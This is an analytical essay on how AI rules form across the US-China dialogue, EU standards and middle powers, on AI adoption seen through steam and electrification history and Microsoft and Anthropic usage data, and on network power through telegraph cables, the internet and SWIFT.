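The agreement with the fewest members, between the United States and China, may matter most because those two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement has no power over other countries.

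Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would be useful even between rivals, because the effects of an accident with one country's model could spread to the other. But they have a limit, because a good test for dangerous hacking abilities reveals something about how to produce them.

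The first reported result came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In 2024, Biden and Xi had stated more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

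VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved". "Involved" covers both a general who approves 200 targets chosen by software and a drone pilot who picks a Shahed from a display. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Russia, whose V2U drone probably selects its own targets, is not a party to the understanding.

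The dialogue has also not eased the dispute over chips. Washington announced its rule on rented computing three days before the summit. Bessent has said that American companies' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the talks are unlikely to slow either country down. They can still reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack, but only if someone answers the incident channel and the other side believes them. No one outside the two governments knows whether either has used it.

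### Rules that form without a treaty

Technical standards determine much of what an AI product must do. EU law requires companies to mark AI-generated images, text and sound so that a computer can recognise them, but it leaves the method open. Under a voluntary code from June 2026, most material other than text should carry at least two layers of marking, including signed and dated information inside the file, according to Dagens PS. Services already on the market, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, had until 2 December to start marking. The code's drafters therefore decided much of what the law means in practice. Technical committees can also delay a law, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI.

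Sytnik describes how China spreads its standards by proposing texts, starting technical committees, placing its experts in standards bodies and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. A country that accepts a Chinese weather-warning system may then have to use the same formats in its next system. This gives China structural power in Strange's sense without a vote in Shanghai.

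Contracts extend rules to places that have no AI law. The American chip rule works partly this way, because the data centre passes the exporter's questions about ownership on to its customers. A developer's terms of use bind a clinic in Nairobi as much as one in New York. But the state can overrule a contract, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon treated its restrictions as a security risk. European regulators are also unlikely to accept a contract in place of safeguards. William Fry advises that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that it had taken adequate measures against the newly banned images.

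The leading companies also make rules through their own policies. Anthropic chose which foreign electricity and water suppliers would get Mythos, and it is helping to write the scale for rating jailbreaks. Such policies can take effect worldwide in a day, far faster than a treaty, and a company can change them just as fast. The people affected have no vote and usually no right of appeal.

### Whether countries in between gain by brokering

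If two great powers distrust each other, a country with ties to both might gain influence by acting as a broker between them. Tran (2026) develops this argument in *Brokerage in the Black Box* about "technological swing states", middle powers that have real technical capacity and are not fully committed to either side.

Tran's argument starts from the problem that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with access to all its parameters. Regulators therefore judge the process around a model, using audits, certificates and incident reports, much as they approve medicines that doctors don't completely understand. Washington and Beijing also cannot verify each other's claims about their models. Tran infers that a trusted third country could gain influence by certifying systems and translating between the two countries' rules.

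Tran finds a different strategy in each of three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It sells more than half of its semiconductor exports to China but is an American ally, so choosing either side would endanger its exports or its alliance. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different powers on different subjects and publishes AI auditing frameworks that companies elsewhere have adopted. India tries to change the focus of the discussion, and as host of the 2023 G20 summit it moved attention from security towards development.

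The waivers are the best evidence, because they gave Samsung and SK Hynix time to plan investments worth billions of dollars. But Washington could withdraw them when it wanted, and in August 2025 it announced that it would end the open-ended waivers that December. It later replaced them with annual approvals. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden administration's chip rule as a protection, although the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would end that rule. Both protections look more like concessions to a useful ally than rewards for acting as a broker.

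Singapore's case has weakened since Tran wrote. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips there, so Singapore's good reputation in AI governance and its membership of the American-led Pax Silica have not so far brought it easier access to chips. It is also considering an invitation to join WAICO, and may end up belonging to both groups.

India has had some success in setting agendas. It held a global AI summit in 2026, and the BRICS declaration agreed in Delhi that September welcomed Shanghai's AI conference without mentioning WAICO. As host, India probably influenced that omission, although three other BRICS members were also outside WAICO and had the same reason to prefer it. The omission was a modest achievement, since seven BRICS members had already signed WAICO's treaty.

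Research ties do not support Tran's choice of three countries as mediators either. Gallo and colleagues found that all three had moved towards China and away from the United States in their research collaboration, while France, Italy and the Netherlands had moved closer to both. This is only a partial test, because the data end in 2021 and diplomats can mediate where scientists do not collaborate. But it suggests that some of the likeliest mediators are in Europe, which Tran admits neglecting.

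The argument's largest gap is that it does not show that a well-placed state can change an outcome. Tran calls the paper an initial exploration and does not claim to have shown what causes influence. The paper gives no example of either great power changing a rule because a swing state had certified a model. A certifier would also need access to the model, which the developer or its government could refuse. And when the United States and China wanted to discuss testing and accidents, they talked to each other directly.

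Brokers could still be useful to third parties. A Vietnamese hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese system might trust a Singaporean audit more than either seller's own. If many buyers in South-East Asia insisted on such audits, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to submit to them. This influence would come from buying power, as Europe's does, so a small country would need to organise its neighbours to have enough of it.

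### Whether fragmented rules restrain the powerful

One argument for having several rule-makers is that no government can shut them all down. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with American AI companies, but the European Commission can still question those companies. A single world regulator might be weaker because its most powerful members would shape its mandate. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. The EU has been considering a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over, but the United States is unlikely to accept one with inspectors like those who check nuclear plants.

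The argument against having many rule-makers is that companies and governments can choose among the rules, and that small states lack the staff to enforce any. How much choice a company has depends on the activity. To sell a product in 50 countries, it must satisfy all 50, so each regulator adds a check. But to train a model or publish its weights, it needs only one country that allows it. More rule-makers therefore mean more protection for consumers and job applicants, but they do little to restrain the building of frontier models while the United States and China permit it.

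Most of these rules do not cover military AI. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence, the General Assembly limited its panel and dialogue to non-military uses, and WAICO's treaty covers only civilian uses. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), also excludes national defence. Governments can agree on this exclusion even when they agree on little else. Of these arrangements, only the unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi covers AI in war.

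Restricting an American model that Washington considers safe would be the real test of the Commission's new powers. American officials could treat the restriction as a trade barrier and threaten tariffs, and Europe depends on American chips and cloud services. If the Commission went ahead anyway and the developer changed the model for all its customers, the European restriction would in effect apply worldwide. But the developer might instead withdraw the model only from Europe, leaving it unchanged for users elsewhere.

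## Steam, electricity and the spread of general-purpose technologies

A country's economic power depends more on how its own businesses use AI than on its regulators' ability to change what AI companies sell. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that most of an economy can use, like the steam engine or electricity. Both began in a few places and spread around the world, but not all the countries they reached grew rich.

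### Britain's lead in steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, and his patent lasted until 1800. Britain also tried to keep its industrial knowledge from foreigners. It barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of many machines until 1843. Like today's American rules, these controls covered people as well as goods, and people evaded them. Samuel Slater, who had worked in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 having memorised the design of its machinery, and helped set up a successful spinning mill there.

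Britain was the leading industrial power for most of the nineteenth century. The United States overtook it in manufacturing output before 1900, and Germany did so before the First World War. By then, industrial production was less centralised, with several leading countries rather than one.

Most of Asia, Africa and Latin America did not industrialise in that period, and their incomes fell far behind those of industrial countries. Economists call this the Great Divergence. The same technologies therefore spread power among a handful of industrial states while increasing those states' combined advantage over everyone else.

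### Leading industries or wide adoption

A common theory, known as the leading-sector theory, is that one industrial country overtakes another by dominating the newest fast-growing industry and keeping the profits. In the 1980s, this theory made American policymakers fear that Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

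Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the theory in a 2024 book. According to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from his university's Elliott School, he asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, whichever state invented them. His answer is that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. He told ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he concentrates on economic power because a state can convert it into military strength and reputation.

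The two theories predict different historical patterns. If the leading industry matters most, the rising power should pull ahead early, with most of its growth coming from a few sectors. If wide adoption matters most, the rising power should pull ahead decades after the invention, with growth in many sectors at once.

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the British one, he gives more credit to the spread of machinery across many trades than to the cotton industry. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more ordinary mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.

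In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry. Ding attributes America's rise above its rivals mainly to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American factories used for products as different as guns, sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges also trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.

Japan, his third case, led in several of the most promising electronics industries in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, gives Ding's explanation that American businesses used computers more widely and could hire from a much larger pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

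Engineers matter so much to the theory because a general-purpose technology has to be adapted to each use. A furniture maker cannot do much with a computer until somebody adapts it to cutting wood or tracking orders. A small company that could never hire a famous inventor may be able to hire a graduate who knows the standard methods. Ding calls the schools and training that produce such people "skill infrastructure". He judged that the United States was better placed than China to build this infrastructure for AI, and told The Wire China that America is better at spreading important technologies.

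Three cases are a small sample, and in each the countries differed in many other ways. The United States had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s and had an ageing population. Germany also fits the theory poorly, because it overtook Britain while excelling in the kind of industry that Ding thinks matters less. The investment bank UBS, summarising the book, names both Germany and the United States as successors to Britain's dominance.

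Leading an industry is also hard to separate from using its products well. A country that makes the best computers is likely to train programmers early, and its other businesses learn from the computer makers. The United States led in both using computers and much of computing itself, so its success against Japan does not show that adoption alone was enough.

Ding's theory is about growth over decades and does not cover the power to cut others off. A leading industry can give a state that power, as ASML does for the Netherlands, long before the technology has raised productivity elsewhere in its economy. Ding also acknowledges that forecasting which technologies will have such wide effects is speculative, and his advice on AI depends on AI being one of them.

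### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers with electric motors to try to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, a guide to David's argument.

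A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a shaft running through the building. Belts connected the shaft to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the belts could reach them, even if workers then had to carry materials back and forth.

The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the drive shafts. This brought almost no measurable gain, as Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The larger gain came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then do without the shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories, and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. American productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. David and Wright,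 in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, do not regard this surge as purely technological, and compare American electrification with Britain's different course.

Owners had a good reason to wait. Let v₀ be the cost of running an existing steam factory for each unit of output, v₁ the running cost of a new electric one, and k the cost per unit of building it. The owner gains from replacing the old factory only if

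v₀ > v₁ + k

Suppose an existing steam factory costs $100 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one would cost $80 per unit to run and $30 per unit to build. The owner keeps the steam factory, because $100 is less than $110. A newcomer would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $100 to run plus the cost of building it. Countries where industry is still expanding fast can therefore gain from a new technology sooner than countries with many usable old factories.

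New methods can make productivity look worse for a time. Businesses must first spend money and working hours on learning and investment that do not yet add to output, as fasterplease explains in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) describes a survey in which factors such as company culture, support from managers and the handling of talent were more than twice as strongly associated with AI's perceived effect as workers' own attitudes and behaviour were. The survey covered 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used AI, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). The result fits David's account, but the survey measured workers' impressions rather than output, and Microsoft sells both AI and advice on using it.

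The delay may be shorter for AI than the 40 years in David's account of electrification. Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings, whereas an office that already has computers can change its procedures without altering its building. The delay should be longer in hospitals, factories and government departments, where AI has to work with old equipment and several people may need to approve a change.

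### When a technology arrives and how much a country uses it

The best evidence on technology and the Great Divergence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. They followed the spread of 25 technologies across 132 countries over two centuries, according to a summary quoted by the blogger himaginary (2013). They separate the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity with which the country eventually uses it. A simplified version of the idea is

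U(t) = m × F(t − s − D)

where U is a country's use of the technology in year t, s is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the technology spreads. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. A lower m, the intensity, makes it level off at a lower height.

In a hypothetical example, an old technology reaches a rich country after 10 years and a poor one after 60, and the rich country ends up using it 1.5 times as much. A newer technology reaches them after 5 and 10 years, but the rich country ends up using it three times as much. The gap in arrival shrinks from 50 years to 5, while the ratio of their use doubles.

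*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) documents this pattern. Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they once did, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has grown. Late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

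In the 2013 version of their paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two changes account for 80 per cent of the divergence since 1820. Their model multiplies the income gap by 3.2. A small difference in growth is enough to do that if it lasts. If rich countries grow faster by g a year for T years, the gap is multiplied by e^(gT), so a difference of 0.65 percentage points over 180 years gives

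e^(0.0065 × 180) = e^1.17 ≈ 3.2

The 80 per cent figure depends on the model, and cause and effect are hard to separate because poverty itself limits use. A farmer who cannot afford a tractor will not use one, however long ago tractors reached the country. The distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used still holds, because it is based on the pattern of use rather than the model of income. Access to a technology can become decentralised while most of the benefit stays where it was.

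### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of AI use by country. For a given period, it estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, one that produces text, images or code. The worldwide share was 18.8 per cent from April to June 2026, up from 17.8 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

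The countries that use AI most are not the ones that lead in producing it. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of use at 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 and Ireland at 49.9. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives 40.6 per cent for South Korea, 25.9 for Colombia and 20.2 for Brazil. The United States, home to most of the best models, ranked only 21st at 33.0 per cent, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*.

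Microsoft also describes a widening gap between the Global North, broadly the richer industrial countries, and the Global South. The figures up to March 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them and the newer figures.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
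| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points between North and South has grown by more than 25 per cent in a year, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both. In the latest quarter it grew slightly faster in the South (5.2 per cent, against 4.7 per cent in the North). If the South keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early 2025 level of 22.9 per cent around the middle of 2028. That lag of about three years would be very short compared with those for steam or electricity.

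Some of the remaining gap comes from older technologies. Internet access is 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South, according to Microsoft. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by internet access gives a rate of use among connected people of 30.5 per cent in the North and 23.4 per cent in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from about 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is only suggestive, because Microsoft already uses internet access to adjust its estimates of AI use, so part of the relationship between the two is built in.

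Microsoft derives the estimates from anonymous data on the use of its own products, so they are weakest where few people use those products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the figures for some countries are regional averages. The count also omits some new AI services. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to widen the count in its next report, which should raise China's figure in particular. Comparing American and Chinese adoption using the present figures would therefore be a poor test of Ding's prediction.

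The measure is closer to arrival than to intensity in Comin and Mestieri's distinction, because it counts a student who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who has AI agents working all day. Microsoft itself cautions that a high rate of use does not show how much a country benefits. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports that 63 per cent of workers in Ireland use AI at work but only 40 per cent say they have had enough training or guidance.

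Anthropic's data come closer to measuring intensity of use because they compare each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot with its share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. These figures probably exaggerate the gap in AI use as a whole, because they cover only one company's product and people in poorer countries may prefer a cheaper one.

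Anthropic also found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person tended to have 0.7 per cent higher Claude use per person. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Governments and businesses in those countries may have more influence over adoption than the overall correlation suggests.

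Neither company's figures cover enough years to show whether AI's benefits will diverge across countries. Anthropic has warned that the benefits may concentrate in regions that are already rich if heavier use brings larger productivity gains, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). That could reverse the progress many poorer countries have made in catching up in recent decades. Judging this requires data on output per worker, not just counts of users, from comparable businesses in several countries before and after they adopted AI.

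### Where AI may differ from electricity

To benefit from electric motors, a country had to build power stations, buy motors and rebuild its factories. AI can reach any office with an internet connection from a foreign cloud provider's data centre, so its arrival depends much less on local industry. The United Arab Emirates had the world's highest rate of AI use before the first giant data centres planned there were complete.

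Improvements can arrive the same way. In South Korea, AI use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than its earlier models. Microsoft considers better language ability a main cause of growth in both South Korea and Japan, though Japan's government policies changed at the same time. If Microsoft is right, an engineering decision in San Francisco raised adoption across South Korea within months. Speakers of languages that matter less to AI companies may have to wait for such improvements. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access.

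Remote delivery also leaves users dependent on the supplier. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, which Britain could not do with a steam engine it had sold to Belgium.

AI might also supply some of the skills that adopters used to need. A small manufacturer in Vietnam that cannot find a software engineer could ask an AI agent to connect its stock records to its orders. Microsoft reports that the number of completed code changes associated with AI agents on the software site GitHub rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. If agents can do most of the adapting, the broad base of engineers that Ding emphasises becomes less of an advantage, and countries with weak universities could catch up faster than they did with computers.

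There is a little evidence that people already use AI to make up for missing skills. Anthropic found that people in countries with lower use more often hand Claude a whole task, while those in countries with higher use more often work through it with the model. People in the lower-use countries may be making up for missing skills, or they may have different jobs. Microsoft's Copilot data suggest that AI could also help people catch up by helping them learn, since users in the South ask for help with schoolwork and learning new skills more than users in the North do. If that learning lasts, AI will add to the local supply of skilled people as well as replacing some of it.

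American employment figures are evidence that adopting AI still requires engineers. The number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Companies may want more developers because each one can now build more with AI. As long as adoption needs engineers, countries with many of them will gain most from AI, as Ding expects.

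If agents eventually do the work without skilled supervision, a country's output will depend less on its engineers and more on how much computing power it can buy or build. A shortage of engineers would no longer hold poor countries back, but their low wages would attract less business, since a foreign company could use an agent instead of opening an office there. More of the income would go to the owners of chips, data centres and the best models. Leading the industry that makes AI would then matter more than Ding's theory implies.

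## Telegraph cables, the internet and SWIFT

Owning the chips, data centres and best models would bring lasting power only if other countries kept depending on them. Much of the world came to depend on telegraph cables, the internet and SWIFT, and in each case governments used that dependence against others. The histories of these networks give some evidence of how hubs form and how long they last once a government starts using them as weapons.

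### How Britain came to own the cables

A submarine cable joined Britain and France in 1851, and a lasting one crossed the Atlantic in 1866. By the early 1870s cables also reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. A message from Britain to India, which had taken six weeks by steamship, now took hours. Hunt's *To Rule the Waves* finds that British firms built, laid and operated almost all of these cables.

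British companies owned two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892, according to IndraStra's *All-Red Line* (2015). The historian Ahvenainen puts Britain's share at about 80 per cent until the First World War. His figure may be higher because he also counts other cables with British owners.

Britain led in undersea cables partly because of gutta-percha, a latex from trees found mainly in the Malay peninsula. Seawater conducts electricity, so the cables needed good insulation, and gutta-percha was the best material. Workers could shape it when it was hot, and it stayed flexible but firm as it cooled (King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs*). Britain's imperial position in South-East Asia gave its manufacturers cheap supplies. Until the 1890s, factories on the banks of the Thames made nearly all the world's submarine cables, and in 1896 British companies owned 24 of the 30 ships that could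 lay them.

London also had the money to build cables. Müller and Tworek, in *The telegraph and the bank*, explain that when the British government decided in 1868 to buy the country's telegraph landlines, investors put the proceeds into submarine cables. A new cable company had to spend a huge sum before it could send its first message, so few companies entered the business. By 1898 one British group, the Eastern and Associated Companies, owned about a third of the world's cable mileage.

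These companies laid cables where there was already trade. The Eastern's managing director refused to lay them where there was "not even a sandbank on which to catch fish". Governments therefore had to pay for a cable across the Pacific, and signed the contract on 31 December 1900. The cable opened in 1902 and completed the "All Red Line", a route linking the British Empire, which mapmakers coloured red.

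Foreign users had reason to worry about the terms on which British cable companies operated. Under terms reproduced in Chest of Books' *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, British government messages had priority, the stations could not employ foreigners, and in wartime the government could take over any station on British territory. The same text describes America's dependence on these cables as embarrassing and predicts that the United States will encourage competing ones. Because the contracts showed that Britain could cut users off, some Americans wanted an alternative before it had done so.

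### Cutting and reading in the First World War

On the first night of the war in August 1914, the British cable ship Alert pulled up and cut five German cables in the English Channel. Britain cut six more in the following weeks. It then targeted Germany's radio stations in Africa and the Pacific, and by September 1915 had also cut German cables in Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian territory, as Fairclough (2020) recounts in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*. Britain's telegraph traffic continued almost without interruption, because its All Red Line cable network had spare routes and the navy protected it.

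Cutting Germany's cables also helped Britain read German messages. Germany had to send more of its traffic by radio, which anyone with a receiver could pick up, or ask neutral countries to carry it. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used American diplomatic channels to send a proposal for an alliance with Mexico. Mexico would receive Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the war and lost. The message passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war, although Fairclough considers German attacks on American merchant ships the main cause.

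Farrell and Newman treat watching and cutting off as separate effects, but in this case cutting Germany off helped Britain watch it, because Germany's remaining routes also ran through places where Britain could listen. A government loses information if it pushes an opponent onto a network it cannot monitor.

Germany tried to build such a network in 1916, when it began linking its powerful radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, with stations in Argentina, China and Mexico. Britain stopped the work in China with Japan's diplomatic help, turned Argentina against the project by releasing intercepted German messages, and had a naval officer destroy essential vacuum tubes at the station in Mexico City. Radio was not yet an adequate substitute for cables in any case. War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth* describes how American officials realised in 1917 that radio could carry only a tiny part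 of transatlantic traffic.

Britain's share of the world's cables had fallen to 42.7 per cent by 1923. A share of two-thirds adds 0.44 to the concentration index, while a share of 42.7 per cent adds 0.18. Britain's wartime use of the cables was only one possible cause of the fall. American, German and French companies had been competing on the North Atlantic since the 1880s, and the United States and others wanted their own cables for trade. Radio would also have improved without the war. By the 1930s, shortwave radio and the Depression had brought the cable companies close to bankruptcy.

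The British hub therefore lasted through the war when Britain most needed it. Germany knew from the first night that it needed another route, but could not build one fast enough while Britain attacked each new station.

### The internet's unplanned centres

The internet's designers wanted a network in which no point mattered more than any other. Its basic protocols break a message into packets and reroute them if a path is blocked. In the 1990s many people, including President Clinton, believed that no government could control it.

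The protocols still work this way, but the equipment and services around them have become concentrated. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor off Egypt cut two of them and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. To save money, networks also began exchanging traffic at shared sites (internet exchange points), so much of the traffic in America and Europe passes through a few big cities.

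American law helped to concentrate online services. Section 230 of a 1996 act protected websites from most legal liability for what their users posted, so Facebook and YouTube could accept material from enormous numbers of people without checking it first. Each new user made the service more attractive to others. Other firms then moved their websites and records into cloud companies' data centres. Farrell and Newman report an estimate that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia. But the figure in the headline of the article they cite is for an entire county, so it is not a reliable measure of Amazon's share.

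In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing how the agency used this concentration. Under its PRISM programme, the NSA obtained foreigners' emails, files and chats from American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook. It also collected traffic from cables passing through the United States. The British agency GCHQ tapped cables that landed in Britain, as its predecessors had done with the telegraph.

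The United States mostly avoided cutting countries off from the internet. Officials thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies, and they feared that other governments would impose controls if the United States did. They even exempted some communications technology from sanctions on Iran.

Surveillance alone prompted a reaction. According to *Network and Structural Power* (Drezner, 2026), China put more effort into its own technology after Snowden's disclosures. But it had already kept Facebook and Google out and built domestic competitors, so the disclosures strengthened a policy it had begun for other reasons. Most other countries had neither a market as large as China's nor as much control over their own internet, and their citizens kept using American services.

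### A bank network that became a monopoly

SWIFT carries the messages in which banks tell one another to make payments. The money itself moves between accounts, often through separate clearing systems. Before SWIFT, banks sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the early 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank developed a replacement and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors did not want to depend on Citibank, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London.

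Banks created SWIFT as a cooperative to avoid depending on one company. It began in 1977 with about 500 firms in 22 countries, and other banks joined because their partners had. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to admit institutions it had excluded, such as the French post office. The ruling was meant to limit SWIFT's power, but it brought in still more members. Nearly all banks came to depend on SWIFT.

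Governments noticed this before SWIFT's owners had planned for it. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the records secretly until the *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006. Many Europeans objected, but the European Union eventually agreed to let the programme continue in return for a share of the information.

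Nineteen Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used SWIFT in 2010. An American campaign group called for their removal, and in February 2012 a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned SWIFT from serving the banks on its sanctions list. Restoring access became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement.

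When President Trump left that agreement in 2018, the EU, where SWIFT has its headquarters, opposed excluding Iran from the network again. SWIFT nevertheless disconnected important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, while saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had argued that states with jurisdiction over a hub must act together, as they did in 2012, but this time the United States got its way without the EU's support. Germany's foreign minister responded by suggesting that Europe build its own payment channels.

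The EU and the United States cooperated again in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the EU ordered SWIFT to exclude seven Russian banks. The EU initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because it depended on Russian energy, which European buyers paid for through those two banks.

### Traffic since the exclusions

SWIFT's traffic grew from 6.5 billion messages in 2016 to more than 13.4 billion in 2024, which suggests that the exclusions of 2012, 2018 and 2022 did not drive other banks away. Traffic rose 12.1 per cent in 2024 (Swift's *Annual review 2024*), the fastest growth in 15 years (Payment Expert's *Does Swift still have the network effect that counts*, 2025). It grew by a double-digit percentage again in 2025, and banks exchanged a record 68 million messages on one day (Swift's *A year of shared progress*, 2025). CHIPS, a large American clearing network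 for dollar payments, handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before (Payments Dive).

The best-known alternative is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which clears payments in yuan. Drezner compares its 194 direct participants with SWIFT's more than 11,500 member institutions. In a network of n members there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 194 members make

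194 × 193 / 2 = 18,721

pairs, while 11,500 make about 66 million. This exaggerates SWIFT's lead, because one direct participant in CIPS may be a large bank that handles payments for many smaller ones. Neither figure measures the money each network carries. CIPS can also exchange messages with SWIFT, so a payment may use both, and growth in one does not have to come at the other's expense.

Even payments in yuan often go through SWIFT. Hong Kong accounted for about 75 per cent of the value of offshore yuan payments on the network in May 2026 (Swift, 2026). The offshore yuan therefore has its own hub, in a territory under Chinese control.

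The traffic figures show that most banks have not left SWIFT, but they don't show whether those banks could leave. If a bank joins CIPS as a backup and still sends every payment through SWIFT, its SWIFT traffic would not fall, but a threat to exclude it would be less frightening. Russia built its own messaging system after Western politicians first proposed excluding it from SWIFT in 2014.

### Drezner's four trends

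Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks the United States still has more power over networks than any other country. In his July 2026 paper, he describes four trends that are weakening that power.

He argues that American officials overestimate how far their networks sustain themselves. For decades the United States persuaded others to join by accepting limits on its own behaviour, but it now tries to extract as much as it can from existing members. His example is research, where talented foreigners come to American universities partly because others have. In autumn 2025 the number of international students at American universities fell by 17 per cent, and graduate students among them by an estimated 24 per cent, while universities in Europe and East Asia gained students. This is good evidence that an attractive hub can lose people quickly, but it is less relevant to payments,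 because a student can choose Munich over Boston without persuading anyone else to do the same.

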